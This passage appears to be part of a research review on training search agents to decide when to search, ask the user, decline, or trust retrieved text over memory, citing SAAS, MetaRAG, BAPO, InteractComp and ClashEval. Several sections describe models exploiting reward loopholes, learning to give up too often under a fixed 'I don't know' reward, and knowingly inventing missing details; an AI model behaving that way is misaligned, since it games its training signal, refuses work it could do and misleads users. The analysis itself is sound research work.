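For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2% and cut the share of needless searches from 5.2% to 2.3%. The paper's abstract gives a much larger cut, from over 27%, but the 27% figure comes from other systems in earlier work.

HiPRAG tested rewards for avoiding two errors: searching needlessly and failing to search when needed. With no reward for good steps, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 59.3% accuracy. Rewarding it only for avoiding needless searches made it too reluctant to search, and accuracy was slightly lower, at 58.8%. Rewarding it only for searching when needed gave 63.3%, and covering both errors gave 64.1%.

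### SAAS: working out which searches a question needs

SAAS (May 2026) compares rollouts with and without search to decide which searches to penalise. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model makes four attempts with search turned off and four with search available.
2. If at least two of the four attempts without search are right, the question needs no search.
3. If none of those is right but at least one attempt with search available is, the question needs a search.
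4. In all other cases the need is unclear.

The reward starts from F1, the measure of word overlap with the reference answer. A fully correct answer has an F1 of 1, and only then does the number of searches matter:

reward = F1 + S if the answer is fully correct, and F1 otherwise

The search term S depends on the kind of question, where N is the number of searches in the rollout and M is the smallest number in any correct rollout with search available:

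| Question | S |
|---|---|
| Needs no search | −0.05 × N |
| Needs a search | −0.05 × (N − M) |
| Unclear | 0 |

SAAS penalises only the searches that a question did not seem to need. If the model usually knows who wrote *Middlemarch*, a rollout that searches four times scores 0.80. If the question had needed a search, and the correct rollout with the fewest searches had made two, a rollout with four would score 0.90.

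These penalties look small next to a reward of 1, but GRPO can magnify them. Suppose that all four rollouts with search available are right on a question that needs no search, and that they made 0, 1, 1 and 4 searches:

| Searches | Reward in SAAS | Advantage in SAAS | Advantage with an outcome-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | +0.33 | 0 |
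| 4 | 0.80 | −1.67 | 0 |

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a penalty of 0.005 per search would produce the same advantages. Even a tiny penalty determines what the model learns from questions where every rollout is right.

This also helps explain why penalising searches on every question can fail. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, searches dropped sharply, accuracy stayed below that of outcome-only training, and training collapsed after about 250 steps. The model had learned to avoid searching even when it needed to. Zeng and colleagues also used a fixed penalty, but their training did not collapse, perhaps because they started from models that already used tools well.

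SAAS takes a similar precaution. It trains on F1 alone until accuracy stops improving and only then adds the search term. When Tang and colleagues applied the search term from the start, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

SAAS also keeps checking which questions need a search, because this changes as the model learns. In one training run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Checking the questions only once, before training, lowered accuracy to 42.8%.

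Four attempts are too few to judge reliably whether a question needs a search. If a model has a 30% chance of being right from memory, it will get at least two of four attempts right about 35% of the time. SAAS will then wrongly treat the question as needing no search. This mistake does limited damage because a right answer after the maximum of five searches still earns 0.75, while a completely wrong guess earns nothing.

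### What SAAS saves and what it costs

The fairest test compares SAAS with the same models trained on F1 alone. The figures are averages over seven collections of questions. The last column covers only questions that the models could answer from memory:

| Model | Accuracy, F1 alone → SAAS | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% → 45.8% | 2.26 → 1.13 | 100% → 60.6% |
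| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% → 52.8% | 2.21 → 1.25 | 100% → 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% → 48.7% | 2.94 → 0.97 | 100% → 45.9% |

SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67%, but the models still searched on about half of the questions they could have answered from memory. Accuracy fell slightly in all three cases, although Tang and colleagues describe the result as reducing searches without compromising accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B made about 130 fewer searches for each correct answer it lost, which is a good trade unless mistakes have serious consequences.

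Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy hardly changed on single-fact questions, but it fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points on three of the four collections of questions that require several facts. The model may have learned to stop a step too early on some of these questions.

Tang and colleagues also found that the 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG model searched on every question it could answer from memory, although only 2.3% of its searches were needless by HiPRAG's own test. That test checks whether the model could have answered each individual query, while the SAAS test checks whether it could have answered the user's question without searching at all.

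### MetaRAG: matching actions to beliefs

*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) rewards the model for acting on its own belief about whether it can answer, but doesn't test whether it can answer without searching. Before each action, the program gives the model a random suggestion to either search or answer, and the model checks whether the suggestion makes sense before deciding for itself.

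During training, the program also asks the model separately whether it can answer the question confidently, given everything it has read so far. The model must reply "Yes" or "No", and its belief score is the difference between the two probabilities:

belief = P(Yes) − P(No)

A score of 0.6, for example, means that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 80% and "No" 20%. A step is consistent if the model answers when the score is positive or searches when it is negative. The reward for the whole rollout is:

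reward = C × (1 + 0.1 × consistent steps / all steps)

C is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Three rollouts show the effect:

| What the model does | Consistent steps | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it can answer, and answers at once | 1 of 1 | Right | 1.10 |
| Searches because it is unsure, then believes it can answer but searches twice more before answering | 2 of 4 | Right | 1.05 |
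| Believes it can answer, and answers at once | 1 of 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The model loses part of its reward bonus if it searches when it believes it can answer from memory, or if it answers from memory when it believes it can't.

Qi and colleagues compared MetaRAG with three other methods, including GiGPO, a general way of training agents that act over several turns. GiGPO assigns credit to individual steps, partly by comparing what happened when different rollouts reached the same situation. The averages over seven collections were:

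| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Searches, 3B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Searches, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 | 39.6% | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

MetaRAG was more accurate than Search-R1 with about a third fewer searches. It was also more accurate than GiGPO, by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.5 on the larger, but used 21% and 39% more searches. That is about 15 extra searches for each additional right answer on the smaller model and 33 on the larger. The comparison with GiGPO is more reliable because Qi and colleagues ran GiGPO themselves but took the figures for Search-R1 and HiPRAG from another paper. Adding GiGPO's step-by-step credit to MetaRAG raised accuracy to 43.1% on the smaller model and 47.0% on the larger.

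### Why the answer has to be right

To see what each part of the reward does, Qi and colleagues changed it and retrained the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| No bonus for consistency | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| Bonus only for avoiding needless searches | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Bonus only for avoiding missing searches | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| Bonus even when the final answer is wrong | 39.6% | 1.12 |

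The last version was the least accurate. If a model can earn the bonus with a wrong answer, it can easily do so by becoming confident and answering early. The results fit this explanation. On each of the three single-fact collections, the model averaged 1.00 searches per question, so it seems to have learned to search once and then answer. On MuSiQue, where questions require several facts, its accuracy fell from 15.9% to 11.4%.

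The second row shows that the consistency bonus saves searches but doesn't improve accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from having the model check a suggested action first, since removing that step lowered accuracy to 40.4%.

Even with the correctness condition, a model rewarded for consistency can become more consistent by changing its beliefs to match its actions, without learning anything about what it knows. Qi and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Training with Search-R1, HiPRAG or GiGPO made this separation worse, while MetaRAG raised its AUROC slightly, from 0.595 to 0.602, which is still not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

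There is better evidence that the model's behaviour improved. Another language model reviewed the 3-billion-parameter models' answers and judged that the GiGPO model should have searched again before answering in 35.6% of cases, compared with 30.1% for MetaRAG. A more informative measure of belief might help further. Replacing the yes-or-no probabilities with a signal from many of the model's internal layers raised accuracy to 42.5% and slightly increased the number of searches.

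### Should small models always search?

All of these methods assume that a model can learn when its memory is good enough. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters should not try to learn this. Small models know less than large ones, so they should search more often, but the researchers found that they searched less. Qwen3-1.7B made 1.72 searches per question, while the much larger Qwen3-32B made about 3. The small models often invented answers or failed to write a search request in the right format.

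A common way to improve a small model is distillation, in which it learns to imitate a larger model's successful attempts. This helped only a little, probably because the larger model sometimes answered from memory, and the small model learned to do the same even when it didn't know the facts.

Liu and colleagues therefore kept only the attempts in which the larger model looked up everything it used, leaving out those with phrases such as "I remember". They call this the Always-Search Policy. The scores below are F1 on two collections of questions that require several facts:

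| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary distillation | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Always-Search Policy | 57.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, the larger model | 60.3 | 73.1 |

The small model nearly matched one about 19 times its size, while making 2.47 searches per question. It also coped better when searches failed. When the researchers replaced 10% of search results with failed searches, models trained to always search lost about 2 points, compared with 12 for the others. (The paper's abstract gives the gain over ordinary distillation on HotpotQA as 15.3 points, but that is the gain over the untrained model. The gain over distillation is 9.7.)

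The researchers then tested whether the small model could safely skip some searches. They found the queries it was most confident about and had it answer those from memory. The figures show how many points this cost on HotpotQA:

| Share of queries answered from memory | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B, Always-Search Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 |

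The large model could skip a tenth of its searches with almost no loss of accuracy, but the small one lost 15 points, which is surprisingly high. At about 2.5 searches per question, skipping a tenth of them affects at most a quarter of the questions, so nearly all the affected answers must have gone wrong. The model's most confident memories may really be that poor, or it may answer badly from memory because it was trained never to do so.

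SAAS suggests a less extreme conclusion. It halved the searches of a 3-billion-parameter model while lowering its score by 0.7 points, so a model that small can learn to skip many searches with training. The two studies used different models, training and scoring, and these experiments didn't test SAAS on a model as small as Qwen3-1.7B. Both results are consistent with the decision rule. When p is low on nearly every question, searching every time is close to the best policy, and learning the exceptions gains little.

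Under the Always-Search Policy, a model also loses the protection that a good memory offers against bad sources. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy assumes the retrieved text is accurate, which is often untrue on the web.

### Small models and an encyclopedia from 2018

Search-R1, HiPRAG, SAAS and MetaRAG were tested mainly on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. All four used training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (May 2026) also follows Search-R1's setup, with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters. On the largest model in the MetaRAG experiments, which has 14 billion parameters, MetaRAG led GiGPO by 0.9 points, about half its lead on the 3-billion-parameter model.

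The common setup makes experiments easy to repeat, but scores from different papers still aren't comparable. The 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG model scores 67.2% in its own paper, which accepts any response that contains the reference answer. It scores 49.8% in the SAAS paper, which uses GPT-4 as the grader, and 42.9% in the MetaRAG paper, which requires an exact match.

A search engine is usually more up to date than the model using it, but the one in these experiments searches an encyclopedia from 2018, and models such as Qwen2.5 learned from text written well after that. Searching never gives the model a more recent fact than it already has, so this training can't teach it to look up current prices or this week's news.

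The skills may not transfer to harder searches either. Qi and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require long investigations. MetaRAG did best of the four, but it answered only 3.5% of the questions correctly, about the same as Qwen3-32B without this training.

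## When should a model ask the user or decline instead of searching?

The training methods above teach a model when to search and when to answer, but some questions have a problem that no search can solve. Three kinds are common, and each calls for a different response:

| Problem | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Ask which Georgia the user means, or answer for both |
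| It rests on a false premise | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | Correct the premise: tigers give birth to live cubs |
| Nobody knows the answer | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | Say that the answer is unknown |

Asking helps only when the user can supply what is missing, and a question with a false premise may not lack any information. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) test ambiguity by removing details, such as a patient's age, that the model must then get from the user. They test false premises separately, by keeping every detail but adding a confident false claim that the model must correct before it answers.

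A search can still help a model find out which problem it faces. A page may show that two places share a name, that a premise is false or that a question has no known answer. Once the model has identified the problem, more searching won't help.

### Guess, ask or give both answers?

A search for the capital of Georgia will find pages about both Tbilisi and Atlanta, but they can't show which one the user means. Unless the conversation has made that clear, the model can guess, ask, or give both answers.

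Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose among these options. Its reward is:

reward = accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the cost of asking a question and β is the cost of each word. The model receives both costs as part of its input. Suppose that the two readings are equally likely, that a single answer takes one word, and that giving both takes nine ("Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state"). The expected rewards are then:

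| α | β | Guess | Give both | Ask, then answer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49 | 91 | 79 | Give both |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 70 | Ask |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 | Guess |

The first row resembles an ordinary text chat, where a few extra words are less trouble than another exchange. The second could be a voice assistant, where long answers are tedious. Answering every reading of a question works only when there are few of them. "How long should I roast it?" has too many to list, and if each reading needs a long investigation, asking first takes much less work.

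The trained model adapted to the costs it was given, even ones it had not seen in training, while models that only received the costs and some worked examples did not. The trained model could not search, and answered from memory or from a supplied document.

### InteractComp: a test with hidden details

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether search agents notice ambiguity, using 210 questions in English and Chinese. Each question describes something obscure using only features it shares with something more famous. One asks for a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, but most of the description also fits baseball. Only a user simulated by GPT-4o has the details that distinguish the two, such as the plastic puck and the fan-shaped field.

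The agent has up to ten steps. At each one it can search, ask the user a yes-or-no question, or give its final answer. Of the 17 models tested, GPT-5 did best, with an accuracy of 13.7%. The researchers also restricted what some models could do, or gave them the missing details at the start:

| Model | Memory only | Search only | Asking only | Search and asking | Given the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
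| GPT-5 | 7.6% | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |

The models could answer most of the questions once they had the details, but searching hardly helped them do so. Having a search tool even seems to have hurt their performance. Of the eight models tested in every condition, seven did worse when they could both search and ask than when they could only ask, though sometimes only slightly, and the eighth did equally well. The models probably used steps for searching that they would otherwise have used for asking.

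Ten of the 17 models asked a question in fewer than one in six steps. GPT-5 asked in 31% of its steps, or little more than one question per task. GPT-4o-mini asked in 74% of its steps but was right only 7% of the time, so asking often doesn't by itself make a model accurate.

The researchers then required four models to ask a minimum number of questions on a sample of 50 tasks. GPT-5 scored 14–20% when it could choose how often to ask, and 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 4–8% to 10–18%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4–8% to 2–6%. Each task in this small sample is worth two percentage points, but GPT-5's gain is too large to dismiss.

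InteractComp is harder than ordinary use. The researchers revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking, so the scores don't show how often agents fail on typical requests. They also told agents not to ask the user to confirm a candidate, so agents couldn't ask the natural question "Do you mean baseball?" When the simulated user could reply freely instead of with "yes" or "no", GPT-5's accuracy rose to 25.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed.

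### Do newer agents ask when they should?

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, tested models from 2026 on 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese. They built 463 obstacles into the questions, each either an ambiguous description or a factual error. If the agent asked about an obstacle, a simulated user supplied a clue. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.4% when the researchers removed the ambiguity.

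What the agents did at each obstacle made a large difference:

| Behaviour | Obstacles passed |
|---|---|
| Search, then ask | 93.4% |
| Guess straight away | 56.5% |
| Search repeatedly, then guess | 51.9% |

The first figure is high partly because the researchers wrote each clue to settle the matter. Agents may search more when an obstacle is harder, so the last figure does not prove that extra searches did harm, but repeated searching clearly could not replace asking.

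Agents generally noticed factual errors in a question more easily than ambiguous names. A page that contradicts the question alerts the agent to an error, but a page that fits one reading of an ambiguous question appears to answer it. Reminding the models that questions might be ambiguous raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

### Training a model to ask

Without training on when to ask, models often ask at the wrong times. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested this in conversations where the model had to work out which object a user meant. A model without this training asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Many of its questions were offers of further help. Training on examples of good decisions taught it when to ask, but reinforcement learning afterwards did not improve it further.

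Other work rewards the questions themselves. Zhao and colleagues' method subtracts 2 points when a model answers too early and 0.8 when its question covers none of the missing details. It adds 0.8 for asking about some of them and 1 for asking about all of them at once. This discourages pointless questions, but it could also teach the model to send users long questionnaires. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question for the information it gains.

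Few of these methods also include search. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one agent to search, ask clarifying questions and answer, but no user replies to its questions. The system adds each one to the search query and then answers it in place of the original question. This rewards guessing well what the user meant rather than learning from a reply. *IntentRL* (2026) trains a separate agent to question the user before a long research task begins. This can prevent a wasted investigation, but the questions come too early to resolve ambiguities that only a search would reveal.

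### What do questions cost the user?

A question wastes the user's time if the agent could look up the answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty of 1, plus up to 1 more for being hard to read and up to 1 more for being avoidable. Asking shoppers what size they want gets a penalty of little more than 1, because only they know. Asking about a price shown on the product page gets a penalty of nearly 2, even if the question is perfectly clear.

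In customer-service tasks with eight models, limiting agents to one, two or three questions cut this burden by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively. The average task score was 49.4 out of 100 without a limit, and it fell by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points. The paper emphasises that agents kept 86% to 94% of their score, but they could earn much of that without asking anything. They kept 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking.

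Question limits worked less well in a research test where the simulated user held between 2 and 20 clues. Limits of one to eight questions lowered the cost by only 15.6% on average, and the score fell from 32.7 to 29.6. A fixed limit therefore suits a short service request better than an investigation with many missing details.

Questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. These participants were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. Some recommendations broke a requirement that the task had stated:

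| Recommendation | Accepted unchanged, no questions | Accepted unchanged, after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations of both kinds, but they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. They may have accepted more partly because their recommendations were tailored to their answers.

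### Why do reasoning models answer the unanswerable?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking for missing information and correcting a false premise both count as abstaining, so the scores don't show whether a model chose the best of these responses. Some questions are about events after the models' training. A model with a search tool should look those up, which Mistral Small often failed to do in the audit described earlier.

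To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even on mathematics problems with missing information. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

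The researchers suspect the training reward is the cause, because it favours definite answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

Two comparisons are limited evidence, but a newer study had a similar result. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures and instructions for a robot, and GPT-5.4 abstained less when it used more reasoning effort. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects. However, Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved results when agents could search and ask the user, so more reasoning may help when a model has a way to resolve its uncertainty.

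Several studies suggest that reasoning models often recognise that a question can't be answered as asked, but answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that models could tell which problems were unsolvable. According to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), one cause is that models keep reasoning after identifying the missing information. The paper uses a reward that encourages models to check efficiently whether they have all the information they need.

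Very little training may be enough to change this. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models to behave as they do when instructed to abstain. Ten updates on one unanswerable arithmetic problem improved abstention on seven test sets, including history and science, and roughly halved the length of reasoning on unanswerable questions. The models must already have been able to detect missing information, because so little training could hardly have taught them to do it in all those subjects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to name the missing information or ask for it when it declines.

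### How a reward can teach a model to give up

A search agent can also fail to find an answer that exists. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (January 2026) introduced Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization, a method for training agents to admit when this happens. They first compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Both versions had instructions to admit when they couldn't solve a question. After training, accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 19% to 4%.

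Giving "I don't know" a fixed reward can teach a model to decline questions it could have learned to answer. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0, "I don't know" earns 0.5, and a right answer earns 1. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly, trying earns 0.3 on average, so it learns to decline and stops making the attempts that might have raised its chance to 60%. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed reward like this declined 53.1% of questions and answered only 30.6% correctly.

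BAPO gives the bonus only if none of the eight rollouts for a question finds the right answer. If all eight give an answer and each has a 30% chance of being right, they are all wrong about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). With a 5% chance each, that rises to about 66%. The bonus therefore applies mainly to questions the agent can't answer.

This test has a loophole. If seven of the eight rollouts give up, only one is left to find the answer, and with a 30% chance it fails 70% of the time. The other seven then earn the bonus, which encourages the agent to give up even more. A smaller bonus would not solve this, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. BAPO therefore adds three safeguards:

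1. Early in training the bonus is off, unless "I don't know" responses fall below 5%.
2. The bonus comes on fully once accuracy on a separate set of questions has stopped improving. If no rollout in a group is right, the program can also sample the group again, up to twice.
3. Even then, a question earns no bonus if its eight rollouts give at least four different answers, because the agent is still exploring.

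With these safeguards, the 3-billion-parameter model declined 16.8% of questions instead of 35.2% and answered 44.8% correctly instead of 37.8%. That is almost as many as the 45.1% it answered correctly when trained on correct answers alone.

Because widely varying answers are usually a sign that a model doesn't know, the third safeguard makes BAPO withhold the bonus on some questions where declining would be right. The safeguard also has little benefit, since removing it lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

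### What BAPO gains

The 7-billion-parameter model's results, averaged over four collections of questions that require several facts, were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 48.3% | 0% |
| BAPO | 50.5% | 35.9% | 13.6% |

For every hundred questions, BAPO prevented about 12 wrong answers and lost about one right answer. By the decision rule, that is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. But the agent still answered more than a third of the questions wrongly, so it detected only some of its failures.

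To check whether the agent was right to decline, the researchers gave the questions it declined to the model trained only on correct answers. That model failed on about 77% of them, so a similar agent could answer roughly a quarter of the declined questions.

The test questions all have answers, and the agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. "I don't know" therefore means the agent failed to find the answer, and the experiments don't show whether it can recognise a question that nobody can answer. BAPO also doesn't reward the agent for asking the user a question or correcting the user. If every rollout misread an ambiguous training question, the agent would earn the bonus for "I don't know", even though it should have asked what the user meant.

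## Which should a model believe when its memory and a retrieved text disagree?

When a retrieved page contradicts what a model learned in training, researchers call the disagreement a knowledge conflict. In *Astute RAG* (2024), Wang, Wan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer about 1,000 questions from memory, then again with ten passages from Google Search. On 19.2% of the questions, one answer was right and the other wrong. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer based on the search in 52.6%, so a model that always trusted the same source would get about half of them wrong.

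A sound reader would first ask why the two disagree:

| Reason for the conflict | Example | Sound response |
|---|---|---|
| The fact has changed | The model remembers Alex Chriss as head of PayPal, but a recent page names Enrique Lores | Follow the newer text |
| The text contains a mistake | A page gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as 300 mg instead of 30 mg | Keep the remembered figure, or check another source |
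| Experts disagree | Asteroid debris or the pull of Mars may have caused the grooves on the moon Phobos | Give both explanations |
| The user wants to know what a document states | "According to this report, who directed the film?" | Answer from the document, even if it is wrong |

In the first two cases, the model has to judge which source is more reliable. Let p be the chance that memory is right and q the chance that the text is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. If they disagree about a question with one answer, the odds that memory is right rather than the text are p(1 − q) to q(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of memory. If p is 0.60 and q is still 0.90, they are 6 to 1 in favour of the text. p should be lower for a fact that changes often, and q should be lower if the page contains an absurd figure.

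### Graded errors in ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how six models, now more than two years old, handle such conflicts. Its 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, then with a document containing the right answer, and then with altered copies of that document. Numerical answers in the altered copies ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. Names and places were changed slightly, significantly or comically, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

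| Model | Followed a false text when memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the text was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

All six models were much more likely to accept a false text than to reject a true one, but they showed some judgement. Claude Opus followed the text in 90% of cases where only the text was right and in 31% where only memory was right. For GPT-4o, the figures were 90% and 61%. The standard prompt favoured the retrieved text by telling the models to use it to answer. GPT-4 followed the text less often when a looser prompt invited it to use its own judgement.

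Models were less likely to accept large errors in a document than small ones. Asked what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, which was one year too early. It switched to 1965 when the document gave that year, but kept 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053. This gives some protection against a misplaced decimal point, but less against a dose that is one and a half times the correct amount.

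Models also followed the text less often when they assigned a higher probability to their answer from memory. Each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues used this link to correct the models' choices. Their simplest method compares the average token probabilities of the answer from memory and the answer based on the text, and keeps the answer with the higher one. This favours the text, because models usually give high probabilities to words they can copy. The calibrated version therefore ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers from the same kind of source, and keeps the answer with the higher rank. Suppose the answer from memory has a probability of 0.80, higher than 90% of answers from memory, and the answer from the text has a probability of 0.95, higher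 than only 40% of answers from texts. The simple method would select the answer from the text, while the calibrated version would select the one from memory.

For GPT-4o the results were:

| Method | Followed a false text when memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the text was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 4% | 61.5% |
| Compare probabilities | 39% | 9% | 69.3% |
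| Compare ranks | 21% | 17% | 75.4% |

(The paper's table gives half of these error rates, apparently because it divides each by all the conflicts instead of only those where the error was possible.)

Comparing ranks prevented 40 errors per hundred false texts and caused 13 errors per hundred true texts. It therefore raises accuracy when the text, rather than the model's memory, is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. In the *Astute RAG* experiment with real searches, the text was wrong in nearly half of conflicts, though the models and questions were different.

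ClashEval has some faulty data. One sample answer puts the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres at 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. The altered documents also make errors far more common than in real searches, so the percentages show how the models resolved the conflicts they were given but are little evidence of how often such conflicts arise.

### Why did earlier studies disagree?

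Studies differ on how often models keep their own answer when a passage contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right answer in a passage with another name, and the models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models followed them about 96% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that such studies tested different situations or texts of different quality. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original person, which may reveal the change, while a passage written from scratch to support the false answer has no such mismatch.

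The paper divides the experiments into three situations, or regimes:

- **The text appears alone.** The model reads a false statement, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, and then the question. The framework predicts that the quality of the text matters most.
- **Memory and text compete.** The model first answers from memory. The user then presents the false statement as a new source that disagrees, and asks again. How well the model knows the fact should matter most.
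- **The task decides.** The prompt tells the model to use only the document, or to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors.

Five models from 2024 to 2026 answered 450 questions from PopQA in the first two situations and 100 in the third. The figures show how often they gave the false answer in the text:

| Model | Text alone | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use own knowledge |
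|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect. Given the same false statement, GPT-5.5 went from always repeating it to repeating it 6% of the time. Gemini rarely departed from the text in the first two situations but did when instructed to, so it could use its memory and seems to have followed the text by default.

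Committing to an answer first helped most with well-known subjects. After committing, Claude followed the false text on 95% of questions about the least popular subjects and 72% of those about the most popular. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 95% and 71%. (The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's figure for well-known facts as 94.6%, but its results table lists that figure for obscure ones.) The commitment had to be part of the conversation. When the prompt only stated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model followed the false text 98% of the time.

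The near-perfect rates in the first column are less alarming than they look, because a person who states that somebody directed a film and then asks who directed it could reasonably expect the same name back. The models would also have answered many of the questions wrong anyway, since their accuracy from memory was only 40% to 62%. It is more worrying that some models were not noticeably less likely to follow the false text when their own answer was right. When the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it followed the false text 98.2% of the time if that answer was right and 98.3% if it was wrong.

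The experiments support the framework's predictions about knowledge and instructions better than its prediction about the quality of the text. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the statements, so the evidence for the last prediction comes from comparing older studies that used different models and questions.

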